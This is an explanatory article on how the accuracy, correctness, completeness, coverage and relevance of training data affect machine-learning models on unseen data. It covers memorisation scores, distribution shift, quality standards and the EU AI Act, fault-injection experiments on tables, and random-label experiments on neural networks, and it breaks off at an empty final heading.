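# Data quality in machine learning: how accuracy, correctness, completeness and relevance of training data affect performance on unseen data

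## What data quality means for a model that must handle unseen data

Data quality in machine learning is how fit a dataset is for training or testing a model. A dataset can contain wrong values, wrong labels, blanks, repeated entries and columns irrelevant to the task, and it can lack whole kinds of cases. Researchers describe these faults along several dimensions, including accuracy, completeness and relevance. Most of these dimensions come from work on business databases in the 1980s and 1990s, when the typical user of data was an employee looking up a customer's record.

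For that employee, one wrong address means one misdirected letter. Training a model, by contrast, combines thousands or billions of records into a single rule, which the developer then applies to records that nobody has yet collected. A fault in the data does harm only to the extent that it distorts the rule, and some faults distort it far more than others.

### Training error, expected error and the gap

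Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from examples. Each example pairs an input, written x, with a label, written y. The input might be a row of a table, an X-ray or a paragraph of text, and its recorded properties are called features. The label is the answer the model should give, such as "spam", "pneumonia" or a price. A training algorithm runs the inputs through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the mismatch. For a neural network, this cycle repeats many thousands of times. Language models are trained the same way, with the text so far as the input and the next word as the label, so nobody has to write labels by hand.

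Call the finished model h and the number of training examples n. The training error is the share of training examples that h gets wrong:

training error = (number of examples i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

A low training error is easy to get. A program that stores every training example and answers "no" to everything else has a training error of zero, and it is worthless. What the developer wants is a low expected error, which is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. How well a model performs on new examples is its generalisation, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors:

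generalisation gap = expected error − training error

Developers cannot compute the expected error exactly, because it covers every example the source could produce, so they estimate it on examples held out from training. They usually split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set that they should not use until the end. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation, which means splitting the data into, say, five parts, training five times with a different part left out each time, and averaging the errors on the left-out parts. Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a model gets right.

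An error rate e estimated from m held-out examples has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/m). If a model errs on 10% of 1,000 test examples, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. A fault in the training data that lowers test accuracy by half a percentage point would be hard to detect with a test set of that size.

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of the training sample that do not recur in new data. The usual symptom is a training error that keeps falling while the error on held-out examples stalls or rises. The model with the smallest gap between the two errors is not necessarily the best. For example, a model with a training error of 0% and an expected error of 8% on new data is better than one with errors of 12% and 13%, even though its gap is much larger.

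Classical learning theory bounds a model's expected error on new data by its training error plus a term that grows with the model's complexity. On this view, a developer should not fit every training example, because fitting outliers or mislabelled examples adds complexity without improving accuracy on new data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that modern practice matches this picture poorly. Standard training algorithms for deep networks typically get 95–100% of the training examples right even where test accuracy is much lower, and they usually fit obvious outliers and mislabelled examples too. They also reach high training accuracy on large datasets with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn and the network can only memorise the labels.

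### Memorisation

A mislabelled example gives a clean way to define memory. If nothing in the rest of the dataset points to its label, a model can reproduce the label only by having trained on that very example. Feldman and Zhang use a leave-one-out test that Feldman had proposed earlier. Take a training set S and one example i in it. Train on S many times, since random elements such as the starting parameters vary from run to run, and record how often the model gives example i its recorded label. Then remove i from S and do the same again. The memorisation score is the difference between the two probabilities:

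mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when trained with i] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when trained without i]

A prediction counts as right if it matches the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. If a photograph of a fox is labelled "dog", 97 of 100 models trained on it might predict "dog", compared with 5 of 100 models trained without it. The score would be 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92, so the models memorised the label. An ordinary photograph of a dog might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because models can learn to classify it from the other dog photographs in the dataset.

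Computing the score this way is impractical for a large dataset because each example needs its own series of training runs. For 50,000 examples, getting the standard deviation below 0.1 would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Some of the models had then seen any given example and the rest had not, so they could use the same set of models to score every example. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by subject, and 4,000 for the smaller image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100. This still takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Memorization* (2021), which applies the with-and-without comparison to language models, notes that a related method needs around 300,000 models for one small image dataset and rules it out at the scale of language models.

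About 32% of the ImageNet examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang removed those examples from the training set, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised examples therefore improved accuracy on unseen data more than average examples did, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures as well as merely unusual ones. MNIST was the exception because handwritten digits vary little, so few of them needed memorising.

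A mislabelled fox and a correctly labelled dog of a rare breed can have the same high score, so an automatic cleaning process that deletes every high-scoring example removes both.

### When new data differ from the old

The expected error defined above refers to fresh examples from the same source as the training data, but models are often used on data from a different source. For example, a bank may train a model on last year's loan applicants and apply it to this year's. The data that a model receives in use are its serving data, and any difference between them and the training data is a distribution shift.

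There are two basic ways for this to happen. The probability of meeting an input x with the label y is a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels is the product of p(x), how often an input x occurs, and p(y | x), how likely the label y is given that input. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a loan model errs on 2% of young applicants and 30% of old ones, and 95% of the applicants in its training data were young. On data with the same mix, the error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If the bank then opens branches where half of the applicants are old, the error rate there is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, even though the model and the relationship between age, income and repayment have not changed. Training on more examples of old applicants, or giving more weight to those already in the data, would help.

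A change in p(y | x), the relation between input and label, is often called concept shift. For example, if interest rates double, applicants of the same age and income default more often than before. Giving old examples extra weight does not help, because their labels are no longer correct under the new conditions.

The same distinction applies to faults that make a dataset differ from the world it is supposed to record. A clerk who habitually enters late payers as defaulters changes p(y | x) in the table, while a branch that never sends in its files changes p(x). A test set split off at random from such a table has the same fault as the training set. Random splitting exposes overfitting but not an error that both sets share, so test accuracy can be excellent while the model does badly in use.

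### Where the dimensions come from

By the mid-1980s, database researchers were distinguishing accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness, based largely on their own experience. In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) instead asked data users which qualities mattered to them, using a method from marketing research. They treated data as a product that is good if it is fit for its consumers' use.

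They first asked 25 people in industry and 112 M.B.A. students with work experience to list the attributes that came to mind when they thought of data quality, which produced 179 attributes. They then mailed a questionnaire to 1,500 alumni of the M.B.A. programme of a large American university, asking them to rate 118 attributes from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). They got 355 usable replies, or 24%. Respondents rated "accuracy" and "correct" as most important, with averages of 1.77 and 1.82. A factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, reduced the attributes to 20 dimensions.

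Twenty was still too many for practical use, so Wang and Strong printed each dimension on a card and had 30 other people sort the cards. Eighteen of them made piles of their own choosing. The other twelve placed the cards under four headings that Wang and Strong supplied, and 81% of the placements matched the expected group. Five dimensions dropped out on the way because the sorters could not agree where they belonged and the earlier respondents had not ranked them highly. Fifteen remained, in four groups:

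| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation |
| Contextual | relevancy, completeness, timeliness, appropriate amount of data, value-added |
| Representational | interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation |
| Accessibility | accessibility, access security |

The most useful result for machine learning is where the sorters placed completeness. Wang and Strong had expected them to group it with accuracy, but only four of the eighteen did, while twelve grouped it with relevancy. The card defined completeness as sufficient "breadth, depth, and scope for the task at hand", so a dataset can be complete only for a particular task. A table of flats may be complete for a letting agent who deals only in flats but badly incomplete for one who also deals in houses.

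Such a survey has limits. The respondents were Americans in business who had sales, production and personnel records in mind, and 355 replies are few for a factor analysis of 118 items. Wang and Strong reran the analysis in several ways and found 14 of the 20 dimensions fully stable. More importantly, the ratings measure what people consider important, which may not be what damages a model. A source's reputation may determine whether a manager believes a sales figure, but an ordinary training algorithm gives every row the same weight, whatever its source.

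The international standards bodies ISO and IEC later wrote their own list. ISO/IEC 25012, a general model for data in computer systems, separates inherent characteristics, which belong to the data, from system-dependent ones, which belong to the technology that stores and delivers the data. Some characteristics are both. ISO/IEC 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), builds on that model. It lists five inherent characteristics (accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness), six that are both inherent and system-dependent, such as precision and traceability, and three that are only system-dependent. It adds nine more: auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness. The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has the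 same text.

Several of the additions, unlike most of the older characteristics, are properties of a dataset as a whole. In their ordinary senses, representativeness is a match between the mix of examples and the population that the model will serve, balance is an even spread over categories, and diversity and similarity concern how much the examples differ from or resemble one another. A single row can't be unrepresentative in the way that a single cell can be wrong.

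### Accuracy, correctness and the European rules

The term for error-free data varies between sources. Wang and Strong define accuracy as the extent to which data are "correct, reliable, and certified free of error", which makes correctness part of accuracy. ISO/IEC 5259-2 lists accuracy and has no separate heading for correctness, while a European draft standard for datasets names correctness but not accuracy. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of predictions that a model gets right, which is a property of the model rather than the data.

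From here on, accuracy means how close recorded input values are to the true ones, and correctness means whether a label, or a statement in a text, is right. The distinction matters because wrong inputs and wrong labels affect a model differently, even when both result from typing errors. "Test accuracy" always refers to a model's performance on held-out examples.

Article 10(3) of the EU's AI Act sets quality requirements for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 10*, the data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ..." for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable with regard to the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A combination of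 datasets may meet these requirements together. Article 10(4) adds that the data must reflect the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires, which is in effect a rule against distribution shift.

The Act requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Only the relevance requirement is unqualified. The Commission's explanatory summary of the article, which is not binding, omits the qualifications and refers to datasets that are "free of errors". The passage of the preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* applies the same requirements to datasets "including the labels".

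The requirements for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. Stand-alone systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains. Embedded systems include AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The amendment did not change the wording of paragraph 3.

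Providers who want to know how complete their data must be will look to the draft standard prEN 18284, on which European standards bodies began work in September 2024. It is meant to provide metrics and a methodology for "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness", according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute. Experts went through the draft at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the European Commission by 15 June, ahead of a public enquiry, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported. In July 2026 a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still listed it as under development. Once a finished standard passes the Commission's review and its reference appears in the EU's Official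 Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

### Scoring a small table

Until official metrics exist, simple proportions are enough to show what the dimensions measure. Suppose an estate agency wants to predict whether a home will sell within 30 days and has eight records to train on.

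| Row | Type | Floor area (m²) | Distance to station (km) | Folder colour | Sold within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flat | 54 | 0.4 | red | yes |
| 2 | flat | 70 | 1.2 | blue | yes |
| 3 | flat | 610 | 0.9 | blue | yes |
| 4 | flat | 48 | (blank) | red | yes |
| 5 | house | 120 | 3.5 | red | no |
| 6 | flat | 85 | 2.8 | blue | yes |
| 7 | flat | (blank) | 2.2 | red | no |
| 8 | flat | 70 | 1.2 | blue | yes |

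The flat in row 3 measures 61 square metres, but its area was entered with an extra zero. The flat in row 6 took three months to sell, so its label should be "no". Rows 4 and 7 each have a blank. Row 8 repeats the flat in row 2. The colour of the folder depends on which box of stationery was open that day. The agency plans to use the model in a town where half of the homes for sale are houses.

| Dimension | What to count | Score |
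|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | true values among the 30 feature values present | 29/30 = 96.7% |
| Correctness | right labels among 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| Completeness of values | filled cells among 40 | 38/40 = 95% |
| Coverage | overlap between the mix of types in the table and in the town | 62.5% |
| Uniqueness | distinct rows among 8 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| Relevance | feature columns that bear on a quick sale, among 4 | 3/4 = 75% |

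The overlap between the table and the town is the sum of the smaller share for each type. Flats make up 7/8 of the table and 1/2 of the town, so they contribute 1/2. Houses make up 1/8 of the table and 1/2 of the town, so they contribute 1/8. The overlap is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. A cruder measure that checked only whether each type occurs in the table would give 100%.

Completeness also depends on the unit counted. It is 95% by cells but 75% by rows, because two of the eight rows have at least one blank. A training method that discards incomplete rows would lose a quarter of the data. The scores also require different information to compute. A program can count blanks and exact copies from the table alone, but accuracy and correctness require true values from another source, coverage requires knowledge of the serving data, and relevance requires a judgement about how homes sell.

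A data set can score well and still contain a serious error. Accuracy is the highest of the six scores, but the one wrong value raises the average floor area from 73 to 151 square metres, while the median stays at 70. This error will affect a method that works with the sizes of numbers, such as linear regression, more than a decision tree, which only compares values with thresholds. The experimental measures for tables therefore take the size of an error into account.

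The faults also combine in ways that no single score measures. With the errors corrected, a simple rule fits every row that has a distance: homes within two kilometres of the station sell quickly, and the others do not. In the uncorrected table, row 6 breaks this rule. But all four homes with blue folders are labelled "yes", against two of the four with red ones, so a longer rule, "within two kilometres or in a blue folder", fits all seven rows that have a distance. A training algorithm that drives the training error to zero may well learn this longer rule. Once row 6 is corrected and the copy deleted, two of the three homes with blue folders sold quickly, against two of the four with red ones, which is the smallest difference possible with these numbers. If half of the new homes lie further out and half of all folders are blue, the longer rule gives the wrong answer for a quarter of the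 new homes.

### From dimensions to mechanisms

Wrong labels change the relation between input and label, p(y | x), in the training data, so they act like a concept shift that the developer caused by accident. Their effect depends on their pattern. If 10% of yes-or-no labels flip at random, an input whose true answer is always "yes" is still labelled "yes" nine times out of ten, and with enough data the model learns the right answer. If the flips concentrate on one kind of input, the model can learn the wrong answer for that kind, and more data of the same sort will only reinforce the error. Wrong input values attach a label to the wrong x, which blurs or shifts the relation.

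Poor coverage changes which inputs the model trains on, but not the relation between inputs and outputs. The table has only one house, which did not sell quickly, so a model can learn that houses never sell quickly because the table has no counterexample. Dropping incomplete rows can have the same effect if some kinds of case have more blanks than others.

Duplicates give some rows extra weight. In the table, the flat in row 2 counts twice in every average and every parameter adjustment. Duplicates also shrink the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted, independent rows that would give an equally precise average. Survey statisticians compute it by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here one row has a weight of 2 and six have a weight of 1, so the effective sample size is 8²/(4 + 6) = 6.4, compared with 7 without the copy. Duplicates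 do further harm when one copy lands in the training set and the other in the test set, because the model can then predict the test copy correctly from memory.

Irrelevant features can match the labels by chance, and this is more likely when there are fewer rows. Suppose each of the eight folders had 100 meaningless two-valued properties, such as colour, each set by a coin toss. The probability that a given property matches the eight labels exactly, or exactly in reverse, is 2/256. The probability that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. With 1,000 rows, it is practically zero. More data protects against such coincidences, but not against an irrelevant feature that is correlated with the label for a reason. If the agency's best salesman prefers blue folders, colour will predict quick sales however many rows there are, but the prediction will fail once he leaves.

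## Six kinds of fault introduced one at a time into tables

One way to measure a fault's effect is to add a known amount of it to a clean table and retrain the model. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) did this for six dimensions of data quality, testing 15 algorithms on nine tables. The journal version, *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025), covers the same six dimensions with 19 algorithms. The numbers for individual tables come from the 2022 preprint.

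Three tables were for classification, where the model predicts a label: loans from a German bank in the 1970s, contraceptive choices in Indonesia, and customers leaving a telephone company. Three were for regression, where it predicts a number: house prices in Ames, Iowa, ratings of films and series, and prices of used Volkswagens. The last three were for clustering, where an algorithm sorts rows into groups without using labels. The smallest table had 1,000 rows and the largest 15,157. Several already contained errors, so the group first had to clean them by hand.

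### How they damaged the tables

| Dimension | Damage |
|---|---|
| Consistent representation | Replace some category names with invented variants, such as "New York1" for "New York" |
| Completeness | Blank out cells at random and fill them with a placeholder outside the normal range, such as −1 for age |
| Feature accuracy | Swap some categories for others at random, and add random noise to every number |
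| Target accuracy | Do the same to the labels |
| Uniqueness | Add exact copies of random rows, in the same proportion for every class |
| Target class balance | Shrink some classes and enlarge others, until the smallest has 1% as many rows as the largest |

The group uses "target accuracy" to mean the correctness of labels. They raised the amount of damage from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ran each setting with five random seeds and averaged the results. For duplicates, they chose steps that lowered uniqueness by 0.1 at a time, and stopped when the table had grown to five times its original size.

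Their score for a numerical feature takes the size of errors into account:

feature accuracy = 1 − (average distance from the true values) / (average of the true values)

In the estate agency's table, one of the seven floor areas had an extra zero, which made it 549 square metres too large. The true areas add up to 508 square metres, so the column scores 1 − 549/508, or about −0.08. Counting correct values instead would give a score of 6/7.

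For classification and regression, the group set aside 20% of the rows as test data and then damaged the training rows, the test rows or both. Damaged test rows represent faulty serving data, as when a model trained on a carefully kept archive receives forms that customers have filled in carelessly.

The group scored classifiers by F1, averaged over the classes, rather than by test accuracy. F1 for one class is twice the number of hits, divided by the sum of twice the hits, the false alarms and the misses. If 90 of 100 rows belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class has a test accuracy of 90%, but its average F1 is only 0.47, because it scores 0.95 on the large class and zero on the small one. For regression they used R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts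 the average. They scored clustering algorithms by how well their groups matched the known ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

### Which faults mattered

Budach and colleagues sum up the effects as follows:

| Task | Consistency | Completeness | Feature accuracy | Target accuracy | Uniqueness | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | low | high | high | high | low | moderate |
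| Regression | low | high | high | high | moderate | moderate |
| Clustering | low | high | high | low | low | low |

The low effect of wrong labels on clustering is true by construction, since a clustering algorithm never sees the labels.

Missing values harmed classifiers less than the group had expected when the gaps were in the training data. F1 did not fall significantly when less than 40% of the training values were missing. When the gaps appeared only in the serving data, performance fell faster and ended below that of a baseline that always predicts the most common class. In regression, missing values lowered R² sharply wherever they occurred. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, declined most slowly.

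The placeholder explains much of the damage from missing values in serving data. Suppose a linear model adds €3,000 to a price for each square metre. If the floor area of an 80-square-metre flat is missing and the table has −1 in its place, the predicted price drops by 81 × €3,000, or €243,000. A model trained on rows with gaps gives such a column less weight, and a decision tree can send every negative value down a separate branch. Budach and colleagues point out that a placeholder of −1,000 might have given different results, so their figures partly reflect the choice of placeholder. They also placed the gaps at random, whereas real gaps often follow a pattern.

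The effect of feature noise varied by table. On the contraceptive data, classifiers held up until feature accuracy in the training data fell to 0.8, then declined more steeply and dropped below the baseline between 0.4 and 0.2. On the loan data, the neural network lost more than 10% of its F1 after a little noise. Noise in the serving data alone produced a steadier decline, and linear classifiers had lost about 10% at a feature accuracy of 0.5. In regression, performance fell more than proportionally as noise increased.

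When random errors affected up to 20% of the training labels, most classifiers lost no more than 10% of their F1 score. Once the share of correct labels fell to one divided by the number of classes (half, for two classes), they did worse than a baseline that guesses labels in proportion to their frequency.

Random errors in the training labels hardly affected linear regression on used-car prices but made decision trees and random forests much less accurate. The linear model has few parameters to fit to about 12,000 training rows, so upward and downward errors cancel out. A decision tree can keep splitting the data until it reproduces individual wrong prices. The linear model also did worse on the house data, which has 79 features and fewer than 1,200 training rows, because it had enough parameters to fit some of the noise.

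Duplicates made little difference to most models, except on small tables. On the table of 1,000 loans, the neural network's performance dropped with only 5% damage, and on the house table all the regression models declined slightly. The group added copies in proportion to class size and mostly one at a time, so few rows gained much weight. When they let the number of copies vary more from row to row, the house models' performance fell further. Their advice that developers can skip removing exact copies therefore applies to large tables with scattered copies, and it would be rash to extend it to a few rows repeated many times.

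Class imbalance did little harm until it became severe. The training set did not need to match the class proportions of the real data, as long as it was at least as balanced. In the extreme settings, the training set contained only a handful of examples of the smaller class, and the models tended towards always predicting the larger one.

The clustering results show that a low accuracy score does not always mean a column has lost information. Most features of one table, which describes patches of forest, are yes-or-no values. At the maximum damage, every "yes" and "no" in those columns had been swapped, so their feature accuracy was zero, but one algorithm recovered almost its original performance. A column with every value inverted holds the same information as the original. A yes-or-no column with equal numbers of each is in its worst state when a random half of its values are wrong.

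A later thesis at Radboud University, *Automatic Quality Assessment of Datasets for Machine Learning* (2025), also injected faults of varying severity into data, trained a range of models, and found that completeness and accuracy had a large impact.

### Why noisy features flatten a slope

Random noise in the labels of a linear regression leaves its slope right on average. Random noise in a feature makes the slope too shallow, however many rows there are. Call the true input x and suppose that the label is y = 10x. The table records w = x + u, where u is random noise with an average of zero, unrelated to x. The least-squares slope is the covariance of input and label divided by the variance of the input. The noise has no covariance with the label, so the numerator stays the same, but it adds its own variance to the denominator:

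learned slope = true slope × (true variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

With a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the learned slope is 10 × 4/5 = 8. Statisticians call this attenuation or regression dilution, and *Reflection on modern methods* gives the same formula for medical measurements. For logistic regression, which predicts a probability, the factor holds only approximately. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation requires that the feature's effect is small to moderate, that the measurement error is small, or both.

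By this formula, attenuation depends on a feature's variance, but Budach and colleagues made the noise proportional to the feature's average, which is a weakness of the experiment. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the average, a column of floor areas with an average of 150 and a standard deviation of 50 gets noise with a standard deviation of 15, and the slope keeps 92% of its size. A column of construction years with an average of 1980 and a standard deviation of 25 gets noise with a standard deviation of 198 years, and the slope keeps less than 2%. Yet both columns score about 0.92 for feature accuracy. The house table includes a column for the year each garage was built, so some of the differences between tables may come from the units of their columns. The preprint also describes the noise level as a variance in one place and as a standard deviation in another. At the first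 step of 0.1, the score would be 0.75 if the level is a variance and 0.92 if it is a standard deviation.

### Faulty training data, faulty serving data, or both

A slope of 8 misstates how y depends on x, but it is the right slope for predicting y from w. Suppose a new reading is 5 units above average. If x and the noise both follow a bell curve, with variances of 4 and 1, then on average four fifths of that distance comes from x and the rest from noise. The best guess is therefore 4 above average for the true input and 10 × 4 = 40 above average for the label. Applying the slope of 8 to the reading also gives 40, whereas applying the true slope of 10 gives 50. The shrunken slope needs no correction if the serving data carry the same noise as the training data.

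The same example shows how much each combination costs. Suppose there is no other source of error, so that clean data on both sides would give an R² of 1. The labels have a variance of 100 × 4 = 400. A model trained on clean data and applied to noisy data is off by 10u, with a mean square of 100, so its R² is 1 − 100/400 = 0.75. If both sides are noisy, the error is 2x − 8u, with a mean square of 16 + 64 = 80, and R² is 0.80. If only the training data are noisy, the error is 2x, with a mean square of 16, and R² is 0.96. More noise widens the differences:

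| Noise variance (true variance 4) | Learned slope, if training data are noisy | R², noise in training only | R², noise in both | R², noise in serving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 | −1.25 |

In the last row, the model trained on clean data does far worse on noisy serving data than a model that ignores the input.

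Budach and colleagues found much the same pattern in regression. Noisy features and missing values did the most damage when they occurred only in the serving data, and less when the training data had them too. They write in one place that models coped best when values were missing from both the training and serving data. But they also report that, for films and cars, performance fell faster in that case than when values were missing from the training data alone, which is the order one would expect from the table. Serving data with missing values hold less information, and no training can restore it.

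The experiment also tested inconsistent category names. The algorithms receive each name as a separate yes-or-no column. When the group gave each name a single variant and applied it to every row, all entries for New York read "New York1". The column was still consistent, but a model trained on it learned nothing about "New York". With two names per category, some classifiers performed clearly worse once more than half of the values had changed in only the training or only the test data. When both changed, the regression models recovered because the new name had become the usual one in both.

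The problem is well known in medicine, where researchers often measure more carefully than clinics do. A study may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy doctor takes one. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated such differences for models that predict disease risk. They tested precise measurements in development with rough ones in use, the reverse, and rough measurements in both. Differences in measurement alone could distort the predicted risks so much that a model was no longer clinically useful. They also considered systematic errors, such as a blood glucose monitor that reads too high. If the same monitor is used in training and in the clinic, a linear model absorbs the shift into its constant term. If the clinic changes to another manufacturer after training,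 every prediction shifts. A study of intensive care, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026), likewise warns that a model that works on new patients may still fail when measurement practices change, and recommends testing for both.

Training and serving data need not always get the same treatment. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025), based on more than 6,000 regression models, found that cleaning the training and test data differently sometimes gave better test results than cleaning them identically. It also found that cleaning the test data could matter far more than cleaning the training data. Both findings are consistent with the arithmetic. If the noise variance is initially 1 in both the training and serving data, cleaning only the serving data raises R² from 0.80 to 0.96, even though the two no longer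 match, while cleaning only the training data lowers it to 0.75. Developers should therefore improve the serving data if they can, and otherwise be wary of training on data that are much cleaner than the serving data.

### Cleaning real errors

The advantage of artificial faults is that the true values are known. Many public tables also contain too few real errors to affect a model much, which is one reason Budach and colleagues made their own. The drawback is that real errors are seldom spread as evenly as randomly generated ones. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) instead used automatic tools to repair 14 tables, most of them with real errors, and checked whether seven kinds of classifier improved. They repeated each comparison on 20 random splits of the data and used a significance test, adjusted for the large number of comparisons, to sort the results into better, worse and no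 significant difference.

| Errors repaired | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |

The ranking resembles that of the Potsdam experiment, and Budach and colleagues take it as support, but the agreement is weaker than it appears. The percentages count comparisons and don't measure the size of the gains. For missing values, repair was compared with deleting every row that had a gap, so the 49% means that filling gaps in rows often works better than deleting them. Simple methods of filling gaps did about as well as an elaborate statistical one.

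The figure for wrong labels combines two kinds of comparison, so it needs even more care. When Li and colleagues corrected the test labels for a model they had already trained, the score improved in 75% of cases, which is unsurprising because the score is calculated from those labels. When they corrected the training labels, the model improved in 19% of cases and got worse in 22%. Only one table had real label errors. In the other twelve versions, they had flipped 5% of the labels in one or all classes themselves. That is well below the 20% that most algorithms in the Potsdam experiment tolerated with a modest loss of performance, so there was little to gain from correcting them.

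The results of a cleaning experiment depend partly on the cleaning tool. On the one table with real label errors, a clothing table, automatic correction made the model worse in nine of 14 comparisons, but corrections by people led to a better model than the best automatic method did. The two tools for removing duplicates often deleted rows that only looked like copies. The more aggressive one did harm in 34% of cases, against 11% for the one that compared only key fields. Since the right tool depends on the exact fault, *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) formally defines error types, with examples, to help developers choose how to detect and repair each one.

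Real tables usually have several faults at once, but Budach and colleagues left combinations of faults for later work. Li and colleagues tried a few. On a table of credit records, repairing both missing values and outliers gave a better model than repairing either alone. On tables of restaurants and films, unifying inconsistent names and then removing duplicates gave a worse model than unifying the names alone.

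## Wrong labels in the training data

Most classifiers trained on damaged tables lost little performance when up to a fifth of the labels were wrong at random. A large neural network has enough parameters to reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, so it might seem likely to do much worse. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the extreme case in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the true label of every training image with one drawn at random.

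### Networks that fit random labels

They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and their version of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They trained several types of network on each set of labels and kept the training settings the same.

| Network | Dataset | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | true | 0% | 14.3% |
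| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | random | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | true | 0% | 23.9% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | random | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | true | 0.5% | 40.2% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | random | 4.8% | 99.9% |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet. Yet they reproduced almost all of their training labels, and on CIFAR-10 training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels.

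The networks in the table were trained without regularisation, meaning measures that discourage complicated solutions, such as a penalty on large parameters. Adding regularisation did not reliably prevent memorisation. With a penalty on large parameters, the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels, but the small Inception network still fitted them perfectly. The ImageNet network reproduced 91% of its random labels even with two kinds of regularisation. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

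The experiment undermined the standard explanations of why networks generalise. One uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model of a given type can match labels set by coin tosses, from about 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). For two classes, it is the main term that the classical bound on expected error adds to the training error. Networks that can fit any labels have a complexity close to 1, so the bound only limits the error to about 100%. The small Inception network had the same size and images in both runs, yet its generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. No quantity that ignores the labels can explain that difference. This objection applies to Rademacher complexity and also to uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example changes.

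*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that the networks are effectively simple despite their many parameters. A simple class of models would have a small gap between training and expected error. Random labels force the expected error up, so the training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can assign any values to n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 parameters, fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

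### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

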